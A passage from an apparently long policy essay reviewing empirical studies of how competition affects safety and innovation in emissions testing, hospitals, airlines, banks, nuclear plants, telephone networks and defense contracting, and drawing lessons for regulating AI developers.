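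New garages responded to competition most. With no competitors nearby, they passed a slightly smaller share of cars than established garages did, but each additional competitor raised their pass rate about four times as much. They had few loyal customers and could not offer a low introductory price, and 40% of them closed within a year.

The study's main weakness is that it infers cheating from pass rates instead of observing it directly. The garages also chose their own locations. Finally, the results describe competition under a regulator that seldom punished garages. In 2010 the state revoked or suspended the licenses of 175 garages, less than 2% of them.

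### Hospitals with visible waiting times and hidden death rates

Emissions tests are an extreme case because the customer wants the unsafe product. Competition among hospitals has also sometimes led to patient deaths, even though patients want to survive.

In 1991 the British government made National Health Service hospitals compete for contracts, mainly on price. It promoted this competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, used these changes, together with differences between areas, to estimate how competition affected deaths from heart attacks. Hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates and shorter waiting times. Buyers could see waiting times but had little information about the quality of care, and Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals cut unmeasured aspects of quality to shorten waiting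 times.

In an earlier version of the study, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) found the widest gap in death rates around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the additional deaths outnumbered the lives that better medical technology saved. But patients do not choose a hospital during a heart attack, so hospitals may have moved resources from emergency care to planned treatments, where they could win patients. Overall quality could therefore have risen even as heart attack care got worse.

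England introduced hospital competition again in 2006. This time the government fixed the price of each treatment, let patients choose their hospital for planned care, and published information on waiting times, infections and deaths. *Death by Market Power* (2013), by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, compared how outcomes changed at hospitals with many rivals and at hospitals with few, a method called difference-in-differences. Heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). Spending did not measurably increase, and the researchers estimated the benefit from fewer deaths at about $479 million a year.

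*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) reached a similar result with a different measure of competition. After the reform, heart attack death rates fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster in areas where competition was one standard deviation higher. The average death rate was 13.8%, so the gap grew each year by about 2% of that rate. Trends in more and less competitive areas had not differed before 2006, which makes it less likely that the competitive areas would have improved faster anyway.

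It is a little strange that competition for planned operations should help heart attack patients, for whom hospitals were not competing. Cooper and colleagues argue that competition made managers run the whole hospital better. They cite research in which hospitals with management one standard deviation better had heart attack death rates 0.66 percentage points lower. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect and does not rule out the opposite effect, in which competition draws attention away from emergencies.

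Prices, published information and patient choice all changed between the two reforms, so comparing them cannot show which change mattered most. Cooper and colleagues also report a near consensus that the 1990s market never gave hospitals strong financial incentives, which makes its harmful effect harder to explain.

Fixed prices did not always help. *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) found that after the same 2006 reform, hospitals with more rivals gave worse care for hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer, probably because the fixed price did not cover the cost and hospitals lost money on each additional patient. Cooper and colleagues mention that in California, competition at fixed prices was associated with more deaths, possibly because the government paid hospitals too little for heart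 attack patients. Hospitals have no reason to compete for patients they lose money on, even if those patients can judge quality well.

Reviews of the wider literature show no general effect of hospital competition. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* (2024) describes an earlier review of 65 studies of American hospitals, which examined 143 relationships between competition and various outcomes. Of these, 35 were positive, 38 negative and 70 not statistically significant. The count combines many kinds of outcome, so it provides little evidence about deaths. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, July 2026) still described the evidence on hospital consolidation and quality of care as mixed.

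### Airline profits and bank risk

Competition can also affect safety by reducing profits. A company that is short of money may put off maintenance or training, and a company close to bankruptcy has less to lose from an accident. When the United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, many people feared that airlines would cut spending on safety, where passengers were least likely to notice.

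Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the link between profits and safety with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She related each airline's accident rate to its operating profit margin the year before, so that the result could not reflect accidents lowering profits. She also controlled for conditions such as flight length, foreign routes and flying in Alaska. An increase of one standard deviation in the margin (7.6 percentage points) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures at the rates of the early 1980s. Accident rates fell by about 7% a year over the whole period, so this difference is roughly equal to one year's improvement.

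The estimate is only borderline significant in Rose's basic model. It becomes larger and more precise when she compares each airline with itself over time, which is evidence against the idea that good management explains both profits and safety. The effect was clearest for small airlines and did not appear in the accident data for the largest. Rose suggests this is because the largest airlines could raise money more easily, or because the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airline safety, watched them more closely.

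None of this shows that competition caused accidents. Airlines lose money for many reasons, including recessions and expensive fuel. Rose says that her result is not an argument for or against deregulation, and her data show no rise in accident risk after 1978.

Later research complicates the link with profits. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level. Each 10% deviation from the profit goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen's explanation is that managers close to a financial target are tempted to cut safety spending to reach it, mostly without thinking of it that way. If that is right, a very unprofitable airline may be safer than one almost meeting its goals,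 which is hard to reconcile with Rose's results for small airlines.

The evidence on competition itself is more direct in banking. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2023) isolated changes in competition that individual banks had not caused, and found that more competition materially increased their risk. It lowered profits and charter values (the value to a bank of staying in business), and banks moved into riskier services. The racing teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model behave similarly, since a team with less chance of winning has less to lose from a disaster.

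Competition may also make banks safer. *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, by Martinez-Miera and Repullo, discusses research in which competition lowers interest rates, which leads borrowers to choose safer investments. But lower rates also reduce what banks earn on the loans that are repaid. When the paper models both effects, the relationship between competition and bank failure is usually U-shaped, so some competition makes failure less likely and too much makes it more likely. This theoretical result does not refute the measured increase in risk, but that increase may not apply to a market that starts with very little competition.

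Jiang and colleagues' *Competition and Bank Opacity*, another study of American banks, found that after reforms lowered the barriers to competition, banks restated their accounts less often and relied less on unusual accounting for bad loans. So competition seems to have made banks both riskier and more transparent. Transparency helps only if someone acts on it, and depositors with government insurance have little reason to do so.

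### Nuclear plants after their sale

After states restructured their electricity markets, public utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the commercial nuclear reactors in the United States to independent companies, which sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety for profit. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in several safety measures at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity.

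In an earlier version of the paper, Hausman (2011) reports an argument that helps to explain this. An independent owner has a strong reason to avoid shutdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is not running. Many causes of shutdowns, such as faulty equipment and poor maintenance, also make a reactor less safe. The federal regulator can order a shutdown too, so the owner can lose money over a safety problem before anyone gets hurt.

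No American reactor melted down in these years, so the study had to rely on lesser events and cannot show whether the chance of a major accident fell by as much. The sales also removed price regulation and brought in new managers at the same time, and the policymakers who supported them expected benefits from consolidation as well as from deregulation. Nuclear operators cooperate on safety, so they are not ordinary rivals. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman noted that the reactors were aging and that some might have trouble staying profitable in the long run. If Rose's findings about airlines also apply to reactors, safety would be a particular concern at those plants.

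### Why competition helps in some industries and harms in others

Most of these results fit a pattern in which competition improves safety when buyers or regulators can observe and reward safety, and tends to reduce it otherwise.

| Setting | Effect of competition on safety | What buyers and regulators could see and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Worse | Buyers rewarded leniency, and the regulator rarely punished it |
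| English hospitals, 1990s | Worse for heart attacks | Prices and waiting times, but little about quality |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Better for heart attacks, worse for hips and knees | Published quality data, but prices too low for some treatments |
| Airlines after 1978 | No visible change | Accidents, and compliance with federal safety rules |
| Nuclear plants | Better | Shutdowns, which cost the owner money |
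| Banks | Worse | Clearer accounts, but little reward for safety from insured depositors |

This pattern comes from a handful of industries, and such a pattern would be easy to find after the fact. The strongest support for it comes from a comparison within the emissions study. The effect of competition almost disappeared for cars on which it was harder to cheat, even though the garages, their customers and their rivals were the same.

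*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), which covers corporate misconduct across industries, reports that firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. After misconduct, firms did worse in their product markets, but the effect was significant only when they faced competition. Customers can punish misconduct only if they learn of it and can buy from another seller, so a monopolist with a poor safety record might lose very little business even if that record were fully public.

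Sellers may not advertise their safety even when people can see accidents. In a chapter on the economics of airlines, Savage notes that safety is arguably the most important quality of a flight, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. He attributes this to market failures that leave the main airlines about equally safe. This makes it doubtful that AI developers will offer buyers a clear choice between a safer model and a cheaper one.

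### Which side of the line AI is on

For harms to customers, AI mostly resembles the industries where competition helps. A business usually finds out when a model deletes its files or gives its clients wrong answers, and it can switch to another developer. Cooper and colleagues expected family doctors to help English patients choose good hospitals, because a doctor refers many patients to the same hospitals and learns which ones do well. A company that runs thousands of AI tasks a day can learn which models do well in the same way.

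But this works only for failures that are common enough to notice. AI developers compete on price, speed and test scores, which are the equivalent of hospital waiting times. Customers cannot easily see how well a developer protects its model weights from theft, or how thoroughly it looks for rare failures. A developer under pressure could save money on such things without losing business, as hospitals apparently did in the 1990s.

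For harms to third parties, AI looks more like emissions testing. Someone who wants to write malicious software prefers a model that will help, and many ordinary users are annoyed when a model refuses a harmless request. The pressure toward leniency is probably weaker in AI, because almost every car owner wants to pass the test, while most businesses gain nothing from a model that helps criminals and some would be embarrassed to use one. But customers also have little reason to pay more to protect strangers, so I don't expect competition to protect them much without a regulator.

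The emissions study is also directly relevant to audits, because car owners chose and paid the garages that inspected their cars. If AI developers can choose their own auditors, competition among auditors may produce lenient audits. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar result for bond ratings, which the companies issuing the bonds pay for. Ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. A regulator could avoid lenient audits of this kind by assigning the auditors or by paying them from a common fund.

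Buyers and regulators have difficulty judging safety when disasters are very rare. The airlines in Rose's study each had a fatal accident about once every six years on average, and even with thirty years of data on all accidents, her basic estimate was only borderline significant. There is no comparable record for catastrophic AI failures. Regulators can also learn from smaller incidents, which were about 29 times as common as accidents in Rose's data, but incident reports depend on the honesty of whoever files them. Airlines reported at most 5% as many incidents on international flights as Rose's model would predict for similar domestic flights, and she suspects that many went unreported. A careful AI developer that reports everything could look worse than a careless one that underreports, so regulators need some way to check for themselves.

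The results for new garages suggest a risk in Corrigan's proposal to make the AI market easier to enter. New garages with few customers had the most to gain from leniency, so a government that helps new developers enter should probably inspect them at least as closely as established ones. Reducing the number of developers might not help much either. The first competitor had the largest effect in the emissions market, which suggests that going from five developers to three would leave most of the competitive pressure in place. Making the emissions test harder to cheat nearly removed the effect of competition without closing any garages.

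## Telephone networks under monopoly and under competition

One company ran most of the American telephone network until 1984, and competing companies have run it since. Few industries allow such a direct comparison of monopoly and competition. The evidence on innovation is good because economists have measured the effects of the government opening the monopoly's patents and later breaking up the company. The evidence on safety is thinner, but it includes a long dispute over whether rivals' products would endanger the shared network, and an example of regulators protecting that network without a monopoly.

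### The Bell System

The Bell System was a group of companies under American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T). *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that in 1974 it employed a million people, about 1.1% of the American workforce. Its operating companies provided more than 85% of local telephone service, and its Long Lines division 85% of long-distance service. Its manufacturing company, Western Electric, had 82% of the equipment market, and Bell Laboratories did the research.

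Bell was a private monopoly under public supervision. The Communications Act of 1934 required its charges and practices to be just and reasonable and barred it from discriminating unreasonably among customers. It had to file its prices and conditions of service, known as tariffs, with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), while state regulators supervised local service. Regulators limited its profits to a set return on its investment and expected it to offer service to everyone.

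This supervision may have had a harmful side effect. Regulators kept local rates low, which gave Bell a reason to seek profits in less regulated markets such as equipment. It could win those markets by refusing to connect competitors to its local networks. The same could happen under Vipra and Korinek's proposal to treat leading AI developers somewhat like public utilities. A developer that could charge only a regulated price for access to its model might favor its own applications over those of other companies that depend on the model.

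Bell's engineers designed the first electronic switches, introduced in the 1960s, to meet a target of no more than two hours out of service in forty years. Bell's motives for seeking such high reliability were partly financial, since a company that earns a regulated return on its investment has little reason to economize on equipment. A fair comparison with later networks would be difficult because they carry much more than telephone calls.

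Bell filed about 1% of all American patents between 1940 and 1970, according to an early version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its scientists invented the transistor, the solar cell and cellular telephone technology, and developed information theory, the mathematics of communication.

### Two arguments about monopoly and innovation

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with market power are the main source of technical progress, because they can pay for long research projects and keep enough of the profits to justify the expense. Bell Labs fits this argument well. When it opened in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with electric communication. Bell could afford to study many of them, because it was so large that it expected to use the results somewhere in the company.

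Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962. In a hypothetical case, a monopolist earns $100 million a year from a product and could earn $130 million by replacing it with a better one. The monopolist would gain only $30 million, while a newcomer that took over the market with the same invention would gain $130 million. If the invention cost the equivalent of $50 million a year, only the newcomer would develop it. Economists call this the replacement effect. It is weaker if the monopolist expects a newcomer to succeed, because doing nothing would then mean losing the original $100 million.

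For example, Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if someone might record the conversation.

Schumpeter and Arrow could both be right about different markets. In a 2005 study of British data, Philippe Aghion and several co-authors found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, the inverted-U relationship that Corrigan mentions. In their explanation, firms with similar technology innovate to escape competition with each other, but strong competition discourages firms that are far behind from innovating, because catching up would earn them little. Bell's history provides evidence on only one side of this curve, the change from near monopoly to moderate competition.

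### The patents that Bell had to share

In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Department of Defense opposed this. Bell Labs had worked on radar during the Second World War, and it now ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. With the department's support, AT&T had the lawsuit frozen in 1952 because of the Korean War. The Secretary of Defense later told the Attorney General that the separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation."

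The two sides settled in 1956, on terms close to those that AT&T had proposed. Bell stayed intact but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked. Before this, a license had usually cost 1% to 6% of the sales price.

Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited 4,533 of these Bell patents. They compared the counts with those for 70,180 other patents of the same age, in the same field and with the same number of earlier citations. Citations to the Bell patents rose by 17% over five years. They rose by 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies.

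None of the increase was in telecommunications equipment, the market that the lawsuit was about. In the final version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also found a lasting increase only in other industries. Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could use Bell's technology but had few customers to sell to. Outside telecommunications, Bell did not block newcomers, and the settlement barred it from competing with them. That ban may have encouraged some of them as much as the free patents did.

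### The breakup of 1984

The Department of Justice sued Bell again in 1974, accusing it of refusing to connect competing long-distance companies and other firms' equipment, and of directing its purchases to Western Electric. The Department of Defense again wanted a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, resisted. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. Seven independent regional companies took them over in 1984 and had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks. The regional companies could not manufacture equipment.

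The former Bell companies soon began to buy more of their equipment from other suppliers. Western Electric's share fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 in about the same period.

Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in closely related technologies where it had not. The two groups had followed almost the same trend through the 1970s. After the settlement, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison would predict (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 more a year. The research also became more varied, since the number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose by 7%.

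Bell's own patents fell by 24% compared with an average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's earlier patenting. The drop may be exaggerated because IBM makes up almost half of that average, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, which could have changed IBM's patenting too. Meanwhile, the Bell companies filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year than a similar comparison would predict, an increase equal to 37% of their earlier average.

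Patents are an imperfect measure, because companies with more competitors may patent inventions they would otherwise have kept secret. But research spending by other telecommunications companies also rose, from about 4% of sales to about 6%, so at least part of the increase in patents probably reflected more invention. Patents in fields other than software and data services rose by 16%, so new rules for those services don't explain the whole increase.

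The study is less convincing on long-term research, Schumpeter's main concern, because it covers only the years to 1990. Scientists later won four Nobel Prizes for work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990, but the monopoly had built the laboratories and hired many of the researchers. The prizes are therefore weak evidence that a competitive company would have created a similar lab.

The breakup supports Arrow more than Schumpeter. It also fits the rising side of the inverted U, although it cannot show how many competitors would be too many. The breakup separated a network that everyone needed from the businesses that depended on it, and about half of the additional patents came from firms that had already worked in the same narrow field and could now reach customers. The result is therefore better evidence for opening access to a bottleneck than for splitting one AI developer into two.

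### Harm to the network

AT&T defended its control of equipment as a way to protect the network. Its tariffs barred customers from attaching anything the telephone company had not supplied, even if it was harmless.

One forbidden product was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not hear the conversation. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. According to History of Computer Communications, a website on the industry's past, AT&T argued that the device harmed the public because it distorted speech and anyone in the country might receive a call from someone using it. The device's maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and seven years later the FCC ruled for AT&T.

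The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). The device affected only the two people talking, and a customer could muffle his voice just as much by cupping his hand around the mouthpiece. The court held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental," which is close to asking whether the device creates an externality. The court also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

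The Carterfone was a more serious test because it connected the telephone network to private mobile radios. In the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole. It said that outside equipment would divide responsibility for faults, and that other manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC found no adequate evidence for this. It struck down the entire ban, but let telephone companies set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved.

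AT&T then required customers to connect other firms' equipment through a protective device that AT&T supplied. More than a million were in use by 1978, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. In 1973 state regulators studied 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' equipment had made service worse. Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

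The danger was partly real, however. When Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries, the FCC assumed that so little power could do no harm, but a design flaw meant that it could under some conditions. AT&T and Phonemate agreed to put protective circuits inside every machine, which also showed that manufacturers could build in the protection themselves.

In 1975 the FCC allowed direct connection for any equipment that met its technical requirements. The requirements and their procedures filled 112 pages. The courts upheld the program in 1977, 29 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint, and a common standard replaced the single supplier. The FCC's *Technical criteria for terminal equipment* (2018) kept the same approach. Equipment must not harm the network, and the FCC presumes that criteria published by an industry council are valid.

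### Mobile mergers and European champions

Mobile telephone companies have since argued that consolidation would let them invest more. Genakos, Valletti and Verboven (2018), in *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications*, tested this with data from 33 countries between 2002 and 2014, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Because high prices may themselves attract operators to a market, which would confuse cause and effect, they used changes in the regulated fees that operators pay to connect calls to each other's networks. These changes affected entry and growth for reasons other than current prices.

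A merger that reduced four equal operators to three would raise customers' bills by 16.3% and each operator's investment by 19.3%, according to a 2017 summary from Cambridge Judge Business School. These figures imply that total investment would fall by about 10%, because one fewer operator would be investing. But the estimates are uncertain, and Genakos and colleagues call the effect on total investment inconclusive. They also measured spending, not whether networks became more reliable or secure.

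European supporters of larger operators emphasize investment. In *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications*, the head of CERRE, a Brussels research center, says European merger policy has often put low prices ahead of investment. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness makes a similar case, contrasting Europe's dozens of operators with the few in the United States and China. The argument is stronger for cross-border mergers, which create a larger company without removing a competitor from any national market.

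In December 2024, Britain's competition authority let Vodafone and Three merge, leaving three network operators, on condition that they carry out a large investment plan and temporarily cap some prices. It is too early to know how well this worked, but because the commitments are binding, the regulator can enforce them if the promised benefits do not appear.

### Outages and intrusions

On July 8, 2022, a fault at the Canadian company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for up to 26 hours. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) traces the outage to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers, and the routers crashed within minutes. Rogers had first rated the upgrade high-risk. After the earlier phases went well, its risk assessment software changed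 the rating to low, so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from senior staff.

Rogers' mobile and home services used the same central network, so both failed together. Emergency calls and a national electronic payment service failed too. Rogers' engineers depended on the same network to reach the company's equipment and each other, so the company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

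Canada had other telephone companies, but they could help only customers who already had service from one of them. Rogers's shared central network was also a common design. So competition did not automatically provide a backup. The competing companies later agreed to let each other's customers make emergency calls during a major outage.

Outsiders could not see everything that had gone wrong because Rogers redacted parts of the full report. The Canadian regulator's case file, the CRTC's *General Information*, lists another company's request to disclose the redacted parts.

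Security failures have been worse in some ways, because customers may never notice them. In September 2024 it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into several American telephone and internet companies. The group breached at least nine, including AT&T and Verizon, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* (2026). The hackers collected records of who called whom, when and from where, and sometimes intercepted calls and texts. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump. Officials now estimate that the campaign affected at least 600 organizations in more than 80 countries, according to Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules* (2025).

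The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) attributes the intrusions to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Several large competing carriers had failed to take basic precautions, probably because customers could not tell which carriers had taken them and much of the harm fell on other people. A monopoly would not necessarily have been safer, since a break-in at a single national carrier could have exposed everyone at once.

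A June 2022 report commissioned by the federal cybersecurity agency had warned the government of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks (Gallagher 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). The agency kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden believes that Congress could have prevented the intrusions if it had come out at once. That is uncertain, because two former officials say the hackers used one of the weaknesses the report described for early reconnaissance but not to get into the networks.

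In January 2025 the FCC ruled that an existing law on wiretapping required carriers to secure their networks. Industry associations objected. The FCC, under new leadership, withdrew the ruling that November, calling it unlawful and ineffective and citing the carriers' voluntary improvements. A bill introduced in September 2026 would create voluntary standards and an optional certificate from an outside assessor. Customers could then ask whether a carrier had the certificate, but a carrier with poor security could choose not to apply.

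### What carries over to AI

Competition changed the answers to some of the four questions more than others:

| Question | Bell before 1984 | Competing carriers since |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly customers | Customers in an outage, and also the people they call and the country in an espionage case |
| Can buyers observe safety? | Call quality and outages | Call quality and outages, but not network security |
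| Does an independent authority check? | Yes, but slowly | Yes for equipment, but network security is largely voluntary |
| Can customers or the government drop a failing supplier? | Hardly ever | Usually, but during an outage only with a second supplier already in place |

The innovation results suggest that the United States would lose less than Americans might fear if no single company dominated AI research. But faster innovation is less clearly good for AI than it was for telephones. In most of the race models, faster capability research leaves less time for safety work, so a speedup like the one after 1984 could raise the risk. The benefit of greater variety is clearer, because it makes the monoculture Corrigan warns of less likely.

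The equipment standard is a good precedent for a common rule, although telephone equipment was easier to regulate than AI is. Engineers could define electrical harm, test a device before connecting it and usually repair any damage. Nobody can yet write a standard that reliably separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one. Requiring AT&T to show that a device was harmful was also reasonable, because a mistake would rarely have been disastrous. If a mistake with an AI system could be irreversible, the developer should have to provide evidence of safety, whether it is an established company or a newcomer. AT&T's conduct is a reason to look closely at any claim that safety requires excluding a rival. Critics now accuse AI companies of making such claims.

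Some operational lessons from telephone networks apply more directly to AI. AI developers also release new systems in steps, and a series of uneventful releases could lead them to relax their checks just before a more dangerous change, as happened at Rogers. A hospital or bank that relies on one model needs a substitute it has already tested, since the existence of other developers is not enough. Salt Typhoon is a warning that AI developers may fail to protect their model weights even when they have the money to do so, since several well-funded phone companies left known flaws open while a foreign government was looking for them.

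Bell's relationship with the Department of Defense may be the most important precedent for a national champion in AI. The department depended on Bell's research, so in the 1950s it helped the company avoid a breakup sought by the government's antitrust lawyers. Bell kept its equipment monopoly for almost three more decades. An AI developer that runs essential military systems could expect similar protection, including against officials trying to enforce safety rules.

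## Defense contractors after the Cold War mergers

The Department of Defense encouraged its own suppliers to merge four decades after it helped Bell avoid a breakup. Economists have since measured how the mergers affected competition and cost, and the effects on innovation are partly known. The industry also includes a submarine safety program that has worked well with very few companies building the submarines. But one customer dominates the defense industry, and no customer has that much power over AI developers.

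### From 51 prime contractors to five

In 1993, with the Cold War over and military budgets falling, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry invited the heads of the main defense companies to dinner. He warned them that budget cuts would endanger at least half of the aircraft, missile and satellite makers in the room, and urged them to combine. The industry calls this dinner "the last supper." Over the next four years Northrop bought Grumman, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon took over Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments.

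The number of large aerospace and defense prime contractors, which sell directly to the government, fell from 51 to five, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The five were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The report also counts the American suppliers of particular weapons:

| Weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
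|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The five largest contractors received 31.3% of contract spending in 2000, up from 21.7% in 1990. More than two-thirds still went to other companies, so the phrase "from 51 to five" overstates the consolidation. Competition is limited mainly in complex weapons, for which the government often has two or three possible suppliers.

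It is also unclear how much the dinner mattered. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes that the industry consolidated only because of it, and argues that other trends mattered as much or more. Department of Defense figures give this some support. Mergers were worth $10 billion to $11 billion a year when military budgets were falling, but only $4.5 billion a year when budgets grew after 2001. Still, the government could have opposed the mergers of the 1990s and mostly chose not to.

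In July 1997 Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Northrop Grumman, and the Justice Department sued to stop the deal the following March, with the Pentagon's support. The two companies competed directly in military aircraft, radar and other electronics. Northrop also sold electronics to companies that competed with Lockheed to build aircraft and ships, and the merged company could have withheld them or charged those rivals more. The companies abandoned the merger in July 1998.

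By 2022 the Department of Defense wanted closer review of mergers and more new suppliers. That February, Lockheed abandoned its purchase of the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne after the Federal Trade Commission sued. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* called the department's new approach misguided and pointed to other barriers to entry, including the very high cost of complying with government rules. The war in Ukraine then revealed another drawback of consolidation. Thropp (2023) reported that, according to a Pentagon official, having fewer contractors made it harder for everyone to increase production. The department's first industrial strategy, in January 2024, again called for more suppliers.

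### What the mergers did to competition and cost

Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, used records of 4.3 million contract actions between 1985 and 2001. They divided the Pentagon's purchases into 97 product markets and used the companies' earlier shares to calculate how much each of the four large mergers should have raised concentration in each market. For example, Lockheed had 21.6% of spending on guided missiles and Martin Marietta had 4.9%, so their merger should have added about 210 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. For guns and similar weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.7% and Lockheed almost nothing, so the merger should have added less than one point. If mergers reduce competition, contracting should have changed more for missiles than for guns.

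A merger between two defense contractors that each had 10% of a market raised the share of spending awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. It also raised the share of spending on cost-plus contracts by 5 points, from an average of 15%. Under a cost-plus contract the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee, while under a fixed-price contract the contractor pays for any overrun.

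Carril and Duggan tested whether companies simply chose to merge in markets where competition was already disappearing. If so, competition should also have fallen in the markets where Lockheed and Northrop overlapped, even though their merger was blocked, but it did not. Carril and Duggan also ran the analysis with randomly invented mergers. These produced a result as strong as the real one 4% of the time for competition and 7.6% of the time for contract type, so the finding on contract type is less secure.

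The government does not seem to have paid more after the mergers. Spending fell in the markets that became more concentrated, although the Pentagon may have just bought less. Carril and Duggan therefore also examined 194 major weapons programs, and estimated that mergers raised costs at the merged contractors by 1% to 2%, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the higher estimate runs from a decrease of about 9% to an increase of about 13%, so the study could easily have missed an increase that would be expensive on a program worth tens of billions of dollars.

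The study's preferred explanation is the government's power as a buyer. Lockheed gets about 70% of its revenue from the US government, so if it overcharges on one program, it could lose the next. Savings from combining factories and staff may also have offset higher profit margins. The study can't separate the two explanations, and which one is right matters for AI because a merger might produce savings but would not create a dominant buyer.

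The study also provides little evidence about safety. Carril and Duggan note that a contractor with less competition might keep its price the same and cut back on field testing, which their data would not show. Under a fixed-price contract, a company keeps whatever it saves by testing less. The move to cost-plus contracts may have reduced this incentive, because companies can bill the government for tests. Officials regard cost-plus contracts as wasteful, and they may be, but some of the extra spending could pay for precautions such as testing.

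### Opening military research to new firms

Innovation seems to have suffered more. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) report in *Opening up Military Innovation* that the quality of the prime contractors' innovation fell relative to the rest of the private sector as they consolidated, even though their profits and assets grew. This does not show that the mergers caused the relative decline, since civilian computing boomed in the same decades and no group of weapons makers could have matched it.

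Howell and colleagues have better evidence on what happens when the military invites ideas from outside. The Air Force had long awarded small research contracts on narrow topics it chose, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added "open" competitions, in which a small company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the available budget determined how many won. Companies just above the cutoff were therefore very similar to those just below it, and comparing their later outcomes shows the effect of winning.

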